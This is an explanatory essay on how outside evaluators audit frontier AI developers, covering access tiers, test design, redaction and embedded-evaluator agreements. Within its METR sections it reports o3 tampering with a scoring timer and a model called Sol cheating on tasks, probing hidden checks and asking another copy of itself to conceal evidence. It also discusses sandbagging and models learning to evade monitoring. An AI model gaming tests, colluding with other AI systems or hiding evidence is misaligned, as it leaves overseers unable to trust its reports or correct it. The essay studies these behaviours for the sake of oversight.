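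Records and staff can give an evaluator information that no test of the model can. Details of the training data, for example, help an evaluator predict what dangerous knowledge the model has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends that auditors interview staff to compare the company's written policies with what people do. An evaluator that reads only the documents might confirm that a release checklist exists without learning that managers routinely skip it.

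One kind of access can replace another only to a limited extent. Log-probabilities save time because the evaluator needs fewer samples. But a backdoor, harmful behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, is very hard to find through queries, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. Documents also help very little if the developer hands over thousands of pages and allows only a week to review them.

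### Access levels and assurance levels

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The Code does name three standards that could count as appropriate, and Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each: AL1 for "best practice", AL2 for "the state of the art" and AL3 for "more innovative" methods.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
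|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, raw chain of thought, helpful-only and partly trained versions, filters on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over how the model picks its words | Adds the developer's test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
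| AL3 | Adds internals, custom training methods and full access to filters | Adds detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Cases where deployment depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues worked from public reports, so they may have missed access that developers gave privately. The access described in those reports often fell short of even the lowest level. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and another with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. A longer period causes delay, and the developer may also keep changing the model during that time and release something rather different from what the evaluator tested.

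Brundage and colleagues start with the conclusion a reader wants to draw, then ask how much confidence in it an audit can justify. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to the whole company as well as to its models.

| Level | Length | What the auditor may still miss | Rough cost | When feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
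| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Problems in areas it didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

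At AAL-1, an auditor can say it spent three weeks querying a system and found no evidence of a particular danger. At AAL-2, it can say it reproduced some of the company's own tests and confirmed the company followed its release procedure. It would need AAL-4 to convince someone who assumed the company would cheat whenever possible. At this level, Brundage and colleagues have in mind agreements between rival states, such as cooperation between the US and China.

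Deep access to one model isn't enough for a high assurance level. A developer has many models, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product, and an evaluator with white-box access to the flagship may know nothing about the others. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness.

They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain access, and probably work, from such a rule. The argument for deeper access doesn't depend on who makes it, though, and the release example gives some idea of how much that access is worth. Suppose an evaluator with shallow access catches 40% of hazardous models, one with deep access catches 80%, and both flag 10% of safe ones. If the chance of hazard is 5%, the shallow review is worth 1.05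 and the deep one 3.05.

If the chance of hazard is 20%, the deciding body will hold the model back unless the evidence is good. A pass from the shallow review only lowers that chance to 14.3%, so the model is still held back and the review has no value. A pass from the deep review lowers it to 5.3%, and the deciding body releases the model. A developer that faces a sceptical regulator or customer therefore has a commercial reason to give evaluators deeper access.

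### o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluations of two OpenAI releases, 14 months apart, show the benefits and limits of better access. METR examined early versions of o3 and o4-mini over 15 days in spring 2025. OpenAI also shared some of its internal test results and helped interpret METR's results, according to the system card published with the models (OpenAI, 2025).

METR got usable estimates of the models' time horizons, about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini, both above the trend it had projected from earlier models. It also found o3 "reward hacking", or getting a high score by a route the task's designers didn't intend, in roughly 1% of attempts. In one task, o3 was supposed to make code for graphics chips run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, it tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timer so that the code appeared to take almost no time.

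METR saw no sign in o3's outputs of sandbagging, in which a model hides its full ability, but could not rule it out. According to OpenAI's summary of the report, outputs might not reveal sandbagging, and detecting it reliably would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning. METR didn't think o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but added that outsiders can give only limited assurances from tests of a fully trained model.

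For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had much more access, including to the raw chain of thought, but still got no time horizon that it trusted. This access was deep by the standard of earlier evaluations, but all the model access METR listed falls under AL1 on Charnock and colleagues' scale, because the list includes no log-probabilities, fine-tuning or internals.

METR's tasks failed to measure the abilities of Sol, the model it tested, because Sol so often cheated on them. In some attempts, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret final checks contained. Counting cheating as failure could understate Sol's ability, since it might have been able to do the same tasks honestly. Throwing out those attempts would leave METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a very capable model. The rate of cheating may also depend on how METR worded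 its instructions, so it can't be treated as a fixed property of Sol.

More access of the same kind would not have solved this. METR could already see what the model was doing but lacked long tasks that the model couldn't exploit. Access did prevent a worse mistake, because an evaluator who received only Sol's scores could have reported a time horizon of more than 270 hours without knowing anything was wrong.

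METR's overall judgment of Sol therefore relied on information from OpenAI, as did its judgment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, to a lesser degree. METR measured that model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, but its low-risk verdict also depended on there being no risky changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it was able to act on. An outsider can't establish any of that by asking the model questions. Evaluators therefore need access to the developer's information even when their tests work, and must rely mostly on it when the tests fail.

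OpenAI disclosed internal incidents, including attempts by Sol to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that such behaviour had come to light. OpenAI had not trained against the chain of thought, which would have pushed the model to hide its intentions, and its monitoring had caught fairly open misbehaviour. METR reasoned that the monitoring would probably have caught more serious scheming too. If a later model looked much better behaved, METR would worry that training had merely taught it to avoid detection.

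That reasoning seems sound, but it relies on facts about training and monitoring that METR largely had to accept from OpenAI. METR thinks these facts can't be checked in an ordinary pre-release evaluation. It has since published guidance on how to analyse a developer's internal incidents, and its list of proposals includes a way to judge whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

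### How the choice of test shapes the verdict

METR at least used its own tasks on Sol. A developer that chooses the test can influence the verdict without hiding or falsifying anything. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much influence this allows when the audience is perfectly rational and knows exactly how the test works.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge thinks there is a 30% chance of guilt and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation and must report the result honestly. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then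 exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts 60% of the time.

In the release example, a regulator must approve the release and puts the chance of hazard at 30%. It will hold the model back unless a test brings that chance down to 1/11. The developer wants to release the model whether or not it is hazardous. Out of 1,000 such models, 700 are safe and 300 are hazardous. The best test for the developer passes all 700 safe models and 70 of the hazardous ones (23.3%). Exactly 1/11 of the models that pass are hazardous, which is just low enough for the regulator to approve them, so 77% of all models are released.

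With this test, the regulator does no better on average than if it had refused every model, because the 7,000 lost on the 70 hazardous models cancels the 7,000 gained on the 700 safe ones.

| Test, with a 30% chance of hazard | Models released | Correct results | Regulator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 0 |
| Developer's best test | 77% | 93% | 0 |
| Test that catches 80% and flags 10% of safe models | 69% | 87% | 0.3 |
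| Perfect test | 70% | 100% | 7 |

The developer's test doesn't look rigged. It never flags a safe model, and it is right more often than the evaluator's test from the earlier sections. But the evaluator's test is slightly more useful to the regulator, because the developer's test errs only by failing to flag unsafe models, which is the worse error for the regulator. High accuracy is therefore a poor reason to trust a test.

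The more sceptical the regulator is, the stricter the test the developer chooses. If the regulator thought a model had a 50% chance of being hazardous, the developer's test could pass at most 10% of hazardous models. If the regulator put the chance at 5%, the developer would prefer no test, because the regulator would approve the model anyway and a test could only prevent approval.

A real developer could hardly tune a test this finely, but it can push the result in the same direction by setting a short deadline or providing only a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests. Some hazardous models will then pass. The developer may have innocent reasons for these limits, but the effect on the regulator is the same.

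Real regulators may also do worse than zero, because they don't know a test's true error rates. Suppose a regulator believes that a test with no false flags catches 90% of hazardous models, but it actually catches only half. The regulator then approves every model that passes and loses 8 on average. This is a strong argument for giving outsiders a detailed account of how the developer tests its models, which Charnock and colleagues include only from AL2.

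#### If the evaluator designs the test

An evaluator with the same aims as the regulator would choose the most informative test it could run. If that test flagged 90% of hazardous models and only 10% of safe ones, the regulator's payoff would be 3.3. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria for this kind of reason, rather than validate methods the company has already picked.

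Evaluators can also use test design to persuade. When the chance of hazard is 5%, as before, the regulator would release without a test. If the evaluator wants every model held back, its best test flags all the hazardous models and 52.6% of the safe ones. A flagged model then has a 1/11 chance of being hazardous, just enough to justify holding it back, so the regulator blocks 55% of models. The regulator's expected payoff is 4.5, the same as with no test. Taking test design away from the developer helps only if it goes to someone whose aims are closer to the regulator's.

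The regulator can also protect itself by committing in advance to a stricter standard than it would otherwise apply. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being hazardous before testing, and the regulator promises to approve it only if testing lowers that chance to 2% or less. The developer's best response is a test that catches about 95% of hazardous models, because a weaker one would get nothing approved. The regulator's payoff rises from 0 to about 5.6, even though the developer still designs the test. The regulator has to keep its promise even when testing lowers the chance of hazard to 5% and it is tempted to approve the model.

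#### If the developer cannot commit

The developer in this model has to report whatever the test finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting the developer withhold a result, but not forge one, makes no difference as long as the regulator knows which test the developer ran, because the regulator would treat a withheld result as a flag.

If the regulator doesn't know which tests the developer ran, a pass is weaker evidence, since the developer may have tried several and shown only the best. If the developer can claim any result it likes, the regulator will ignore its report and approve nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader can't do better with any other form of communication than with full commitment, so 77% is the most any developer could achieve against a rational regulator that starts at 30%.

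A developer that nobody believes has a good reason to have an honest outsider run and report a test, particularly if the developer can still choose the test. Registering tests in advance has a similar effect. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that major medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A register of AI evaluations would stop developers from hiding bad results or switching tests halfway. But it would also let developers commit to running and reporting a test they chose, which is what makes persuasion through test design effective, so someone would still have to check that the registered test was a good one.

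### Theft, leaks and misuse

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Model weights are among their most valuable assets, and a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list the dangers of third-party access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They held three workshops and consulted 39 experts in all, with support from Google, which is itself a developer.

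Their seven categories of risk include theft of the model, reconstruction of the methods behind it, tampering, and access that stays open after the evaluation ends. They rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access. Queries are among the least dangerous, but they still carry some risk of theft, because a competitor can train a copy on many of the model's answers. Log-probabilities can reveal part of a model's design.

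There is little evidence that evaluators cause such harm. The closest case in the RUSI report dates from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights soon appeared on a file-sharing network. Most of the other examples involve criminals, competitors or company insiders. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical and present their severity ratings as indicative. It is hard to conclude from this evidence that the risk is either high or low, because companies disclose few incidents and evaluators have rarely had the deepest access.

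Hurel and colleagues also appear to disagree with Charnock and colleagues about fine-tuning. Hurel and colleagues count it as a way of changing a model's internals, their most dangerous category, whereas Charnock and colleagues include it in AL2, which they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Much of the risk depends on the set-up. If an evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers and the developer deletes it afterwards, the evaluator can't tamper with the version that customers use. But it could still misuse the altered copy before it's deleted, or leak what it learned about getting past the safeguards.

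The RUSI proposals are meant to make access safer without removing it. Developers would keep weights in secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments, and block exports from them. Evaluators would have their security assessed before getting access, and would then use hardware security keys and credentials that expire automatically. Contracts would require them to destroy data afterwards and to tell the developer about any dangerous capability within a set number of hours. Hurel and colleagues also want developers and evaluators to agree on common terms for levels of access and to share information about security incidents, but they do not specify how much access is enough.

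Some of these controls could weaken the evaluation. The RUSI report proposes that developers and evaluators log and review sessions, and that developers look for suspicious patterns in evaluators' queries. But a developer that can read the queries can train its next model on the test questions. Brundage and colleagues instead want a testing environment that the company can't monitor. Secure enclaves might eventually satisfy both sides by hiding the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. The group OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

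Security is a much stronger reason to restrict some kinds of access than others. It justifies keeping the weights on the developer's own servers, where evaluators can still use log-probabilities, fine-tuning and some white-box methods through a controlled connection or on site. For the most sensitive documents, a company can use a "clean team", as in corporate mergers. This is a small group that may read the secrets but takes no part in decisions where knowing them would create a conflict of interest. It would also help when an evaluator works for several competing developers and might carry ideas from one to another. Security is a weak reason for a one-week deadline, though. Hurel and colleagues warn that long access lets a malicious user extract more, but three extra weeks of supervised queries seem to add little to what paying customers will soon be able to do. The more likely reasons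 for the deadline are the launch date and the staff time needed to support the evaluator.

In the release example, moving from the shallow review to the deep one is worth 2 when the chance of hazard is 5%. If a theft would do as much damage as releasing a hazardous model (a loss of 100), deeper access is worthwhile as long as it adds less than two percentage points to the chance of theft. A developer that bears the whole loss from a theft but only a fifth of the harm from a bad release will refuse deeper access at a much smaller added risk of theft than the public would.

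Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors are already allowed to do. This reasoning resembles the unravelling argument about undisclosed results and has the same weakness. As long as a developer can plausibly cite security, outsiders learn little from a refusal, because careful and evasive developers give the same reason. Safer methods of access would make that reason less believable, so outsiders would learn more from a refusal.

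## What can the public learn from an evaluator bound by confidentiality?

A developer that gives an evaluator deep access usually keeps some control over what the evaluator may publish. Its main tool is redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication. Readers then have to decide how to interpret the gaps.

### When a gap is bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed the theory of such gaps in separate 1981 papers, using the example of sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Their result is the unravelling argument described earlier, in which buyers who can check every claim assume that a silent seller has the worst goods on the market. The argument failed in the earlier example because the audience wasn't sure that the expert had run a test.

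Legitimate secrets break it in the same way. Suppose a developer's safety result could score anywhere from 0 to 1, all values equally likely. With probability q, the result contains a trade secret, and the developer redacts it whatever the score. Otherwise, the developer redacts only if the gap leaves readers with a better impression than the truth would. Let t be the score at which it is indifferent. Readers who see a gap know that either there was a secret, in which case the average score is ½, or the score was below t, in which case the average is t/2. Their estimate must equal t:

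t = [q/2 + (1 − q)t²/2] / [q + (1 − q)t], so t = √q/(1 + √q).

A developer can safely hide many low scores even when few results contain secrets. If one result in a hundred contains a secret, the developer can hide any score in the lowest 9%, and if one in ten does, any score in the lowest 24%.

The unravelling argument also requires readers to know which results the developer would rather hide. This is obvious for a used-car seller but less so for an AI company whose rapid progress may please investors and alarm safety researchers.

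An evaluator can repair some of the damage without revealing any secret. Suppose a customer must decide whether to use a model, with the same gains, losses and test as in the release example. Half of the test reports contain a real trade secret, regardless of the result. The developer redacts the result in those reports and also redacts every flag. Out of 2,000 reports, it redacts 270 flags and 865 passes. Only 90 (7.9%) of the 1,135 models with redacted results are hazardous, so the customer uses them all, including the flagged ones.

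If the evaluator may say whether each redaction was justified, the customer learns that 135 of the redactions protected no secret. All 135 hid flags, so the chance of hazard for those models is 29.6%, and the customer avoids them. The other 135 flags stay hidden because their redactions protected real secrets. If the evaluator may also publish its verdict without the evidence, the customer learns about all 270 flags.

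But the customer then has to trust the evaluator. Without test results that readers can check, a verdict is much closer to cheap talk than to evidence, and a sensible reader will discount it to allow for the evaluator's bias.

### From pledges to contracts

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

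According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on September 12 urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* traces the idea of putting outside evaluators inside AI companies to the same essay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the same day, according to thezvi, with a similar pledge to give evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

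Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also committed to independent evaluations in a joint agreement with the White House, according to UA.News. OpenAI calls the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and, in a statement that ITPro quoted, described its own commitment as independent assessment of its safety controls. This promise is looser than Altman's, since a company could arguably keep it without giving any outsider a desk or a company laptop.

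Publication rights proved hard to settle. On September 22, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to cover and seven principles for their work. The principles included time for the developer to fix problems before the assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A later Reuters story, carried by CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, cited a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had since become more open.

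METR published its own proposals on October 14. It asked developers to allow timely publication and private interviews with staff, and to let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on their access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact their reports, but they may dispute the redactions in public. METR, the only evaluator in the third tier, also has access similar to an employee's.

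Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. METR can publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may describe those redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

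In the customer example, letting the evaluator call a redaction unjustified exposed half of the hidden flags. It should also discourage needless redactions, because the developer gains little from hiding a result if the evaluator can tell everyone that it contained no secret.

The ban on architecture details limits what METR can check. Its 2025 verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended partly on the model's architecture having no risky changes. If METR can't see such details at Anthropic, it will have to take the company's word on any similar question, and METR's readers will be indirectly trusting Anthropic.

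Anthropic likened the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' daily work better than their legal position. A bank examiner represents an authority that can demand documents and impose penalties, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it.

The first tier also falls short of Anthropic's own standard, which says that an outside evaluator of frontier models needs expertise, independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restriction. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier and so lacks that freedom to publish. If SecureBio stayed silent about something, readers couldn't tell whether it had found nothing or had failed to get approval. Anthropic said it would consider giving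 SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each agreement has its own scope, and the two whose detailed terms have been published differ from METR's agreement with Anthropic in several ways.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
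|---|---|---|---|
| Team or time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for agreed claims | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Contact with staff | As with a colleague | Employees chosen by OpenAI | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
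| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Facts learned from staff need OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Comments on the limits | May say whether redactions were justified | May explain how limits affected its conclusions | May report refused requests and how limits affected its conclusions |

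Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their controls, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. It plans one report on training and another on the remaining claims. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says OpenAI may withhold information from the team on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

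Apollo can't publish a fact it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the monitoring system misses some internal agents, Apollo could look for proof in the logs or ask OpenAI to attest to the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The refusal would be weak evidence of a problem, since a company may reasonably decline to vouch for something an engineer said in passing. But readers would know there was a gap, which they wouldn't if Apollo had to keep the refusal confidential too. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

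Transluce will study how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce may request more access during the study, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such a model.

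This last rule bars Transluce from saying anything about the internal model, however well or badly it behaves, so the public can't infer anything from Transluce's silence. OpenAI can't use the rule to hide only selected results, but the rule keeps the public from learning about the stage at which, according to Apollo Research, some of the worst risks arise. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so one body with authority over OpenAI will be able to compare the public report with the complete one. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

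Less is public about the other two pilots. METR will run two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training. It will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so it is more an adviser to the developer than an informed intermediary for the public.

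OpenAI's protocols also include "responsible disclosure periods", a practice borrowed from computer security, in which whoever finds a flaw gives the company time to fix it before publishing. For a jailbreak, a delay protects the public, because early publication would teach criminals how to use it. A delay is much harder to defend when the finding bears on whether to release a model. In the release example, the review is valuable only because it keeps flagged models off the market, so a flag that reaches customers or a regulator after launch may come too late to prevent the harm.

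#### Do the pilots keep Altman's pledge?

Third-party evaluators don't have the same access as employees. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). She said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An evaluator that can question only chosen people will probably get answers to its questions, but it is much less likely to hear about a problem it hadn't thought to ask about.

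If an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee who worries about their job could easily decide to say nothing. In its October proposals, METR asked for private interviews, which would avoid this problem.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give the company the final say over so much of what outsiders may examine. Thezvi points out that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge, and reads this as a possible retreat from that pledge. But thezvi also praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in.

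OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for testing the relevant safety claims. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

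The pilots look better on publication terms. When METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. Five months later, it agreed not to redact Apollo's findings merely because they were unfavourable, and to let Apollo explain how redactions affected its conclusions. These commitments may be more useful to readers outside the company than giving the evaluator access to a few more Slack channels.

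### METR's report on Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published the first major report based on this kind of access. It covered how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If models greatly accelerate the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone is ready for them.

The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and began before Amodei's pledge. Anthropic treats it as separate from the embedded evaluators it announced in October. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this work, whereas the October agreement limits redactions to narrow categories.

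METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and saw measures of training progress, how much computing power the company devoted to different kinds of training, scores for unreleased models, its own analyses, and its forecasts for future models. The two main questions METR then tried to answer were whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI.

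To estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, METR used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR concluded that by October 2026 the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

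METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, again with great uncertainty. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

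Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures, estimating in informal Slack polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. METR had already concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim about automated research, partly because of the small sample in the company's survey, the wording of the questions and earlier research showing that people calibrate such answers badly.

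METR also listed reasons its estimate might be wrong. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate real progress. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was. On the other hand, automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

#### The missing evidence

METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In its opening statement, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that the report is not transparent about the evidence. METR wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal for questions this serious.

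This was unusual for METR. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions about any of the four companies, except where the text noted otherwise. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR (2026) had seen the unredacted version and judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and the reasons Anthropic gave for them.

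A company can also keep evidence from readers by leaving it out of the report. Anthropic's February argument about automated research relied heavily on internal tests and a survey that it only summarised. METR found no specific redactions to comment on, and it did not review whether leaving out the underlying material was appropriate. Readers can see where text has been redacted but not where material was left out, so the right to comment on redactions is of little use unless the evaluator can also say what the developer should have included.

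### What a reader can still infer

In November, METR included a table of the important evidence, showing which items it could and couldn't discuss. It also stated that the table or other explanations in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers therefore know that the missing evidence exists and roughly which conclusions rest on it. That removes one obstacle to interpreting a gap correctly, though readers still can't tell what the missing evidence shows.

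The best-supported finding is that Anthropic's progress has accelerated. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the company hadn't released. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models rule out that explanation, but outsiders can't test them, so a reader who accepts METR's figure is trusting both Anthropic's scores and METR's reading of them.

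METR's expectations offer some reassurance on the second point. According to thezvi, its team had not expected substantial acceleration. The team ended up at a factor of two, so the result probably doesn't just reflect what they expected to find.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have used redaction to suppress an awkward conclusion either. METR compared the public version of the company's August risk report with a private one and other internal data, and wrote that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Only an evaluator with access to both versions could have written that. Anthropic left the sentence in, although it was embarrassing for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

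It is harder to say which way Anthropic would have slanted the report if it had tried. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and evidence that its models were improving twice as fast might appeal to investors, but it could also bring regulation. Under Grossman and Milgrom's theory, readers should assume the worst about a gap, but here they don't know whether evidence of faster or slower progress would have been worse for the company. The redactions are therefore weak evidence about the pace of research.

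The forecast deserves much less weight than the measurement. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it said that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, so readers have little besides METR's tentative opinion to help them judge whether the acceleration would continue.

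Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement helps a little, since the company has seen the evidence withheld from METR's readers. But METR and Anthropic looked at the same data, and METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to fit it together. A second outside team with the same access and different leanings would be a better check than the company's agreement, because any difference between the two teams' estimates would help readers see how much METR's verdict depended on judgment.

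### The case for secrecy

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. He argued, in a defence reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that a full account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the costs and benefits.

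The second reason is a good one for withholding some of the evidence. A training method that doubles a company's rate of progress would be valuable to every rival, and publishing it could bring on the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The reason is weaker for figures that show only how fast progress is, since a competitor can't copy a growth rate. Because Anthropic gives both reasons for the same redactions, outsiders can't tell how much was redacted for each. An evaluator that has seen the originals can, which is why its right to say whether redactions were justified matters so much. Anthropic adds that some safety information could help malicious users, but this concern applies far more to working jailbreaks and weapons tests than to evidence about research speed.

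Evaluators have their own reasons to keep secrets. If a developer expected METR to leak information, it would share less, and METR would have less to base its conclusions on. METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material restricted to a small internal group.

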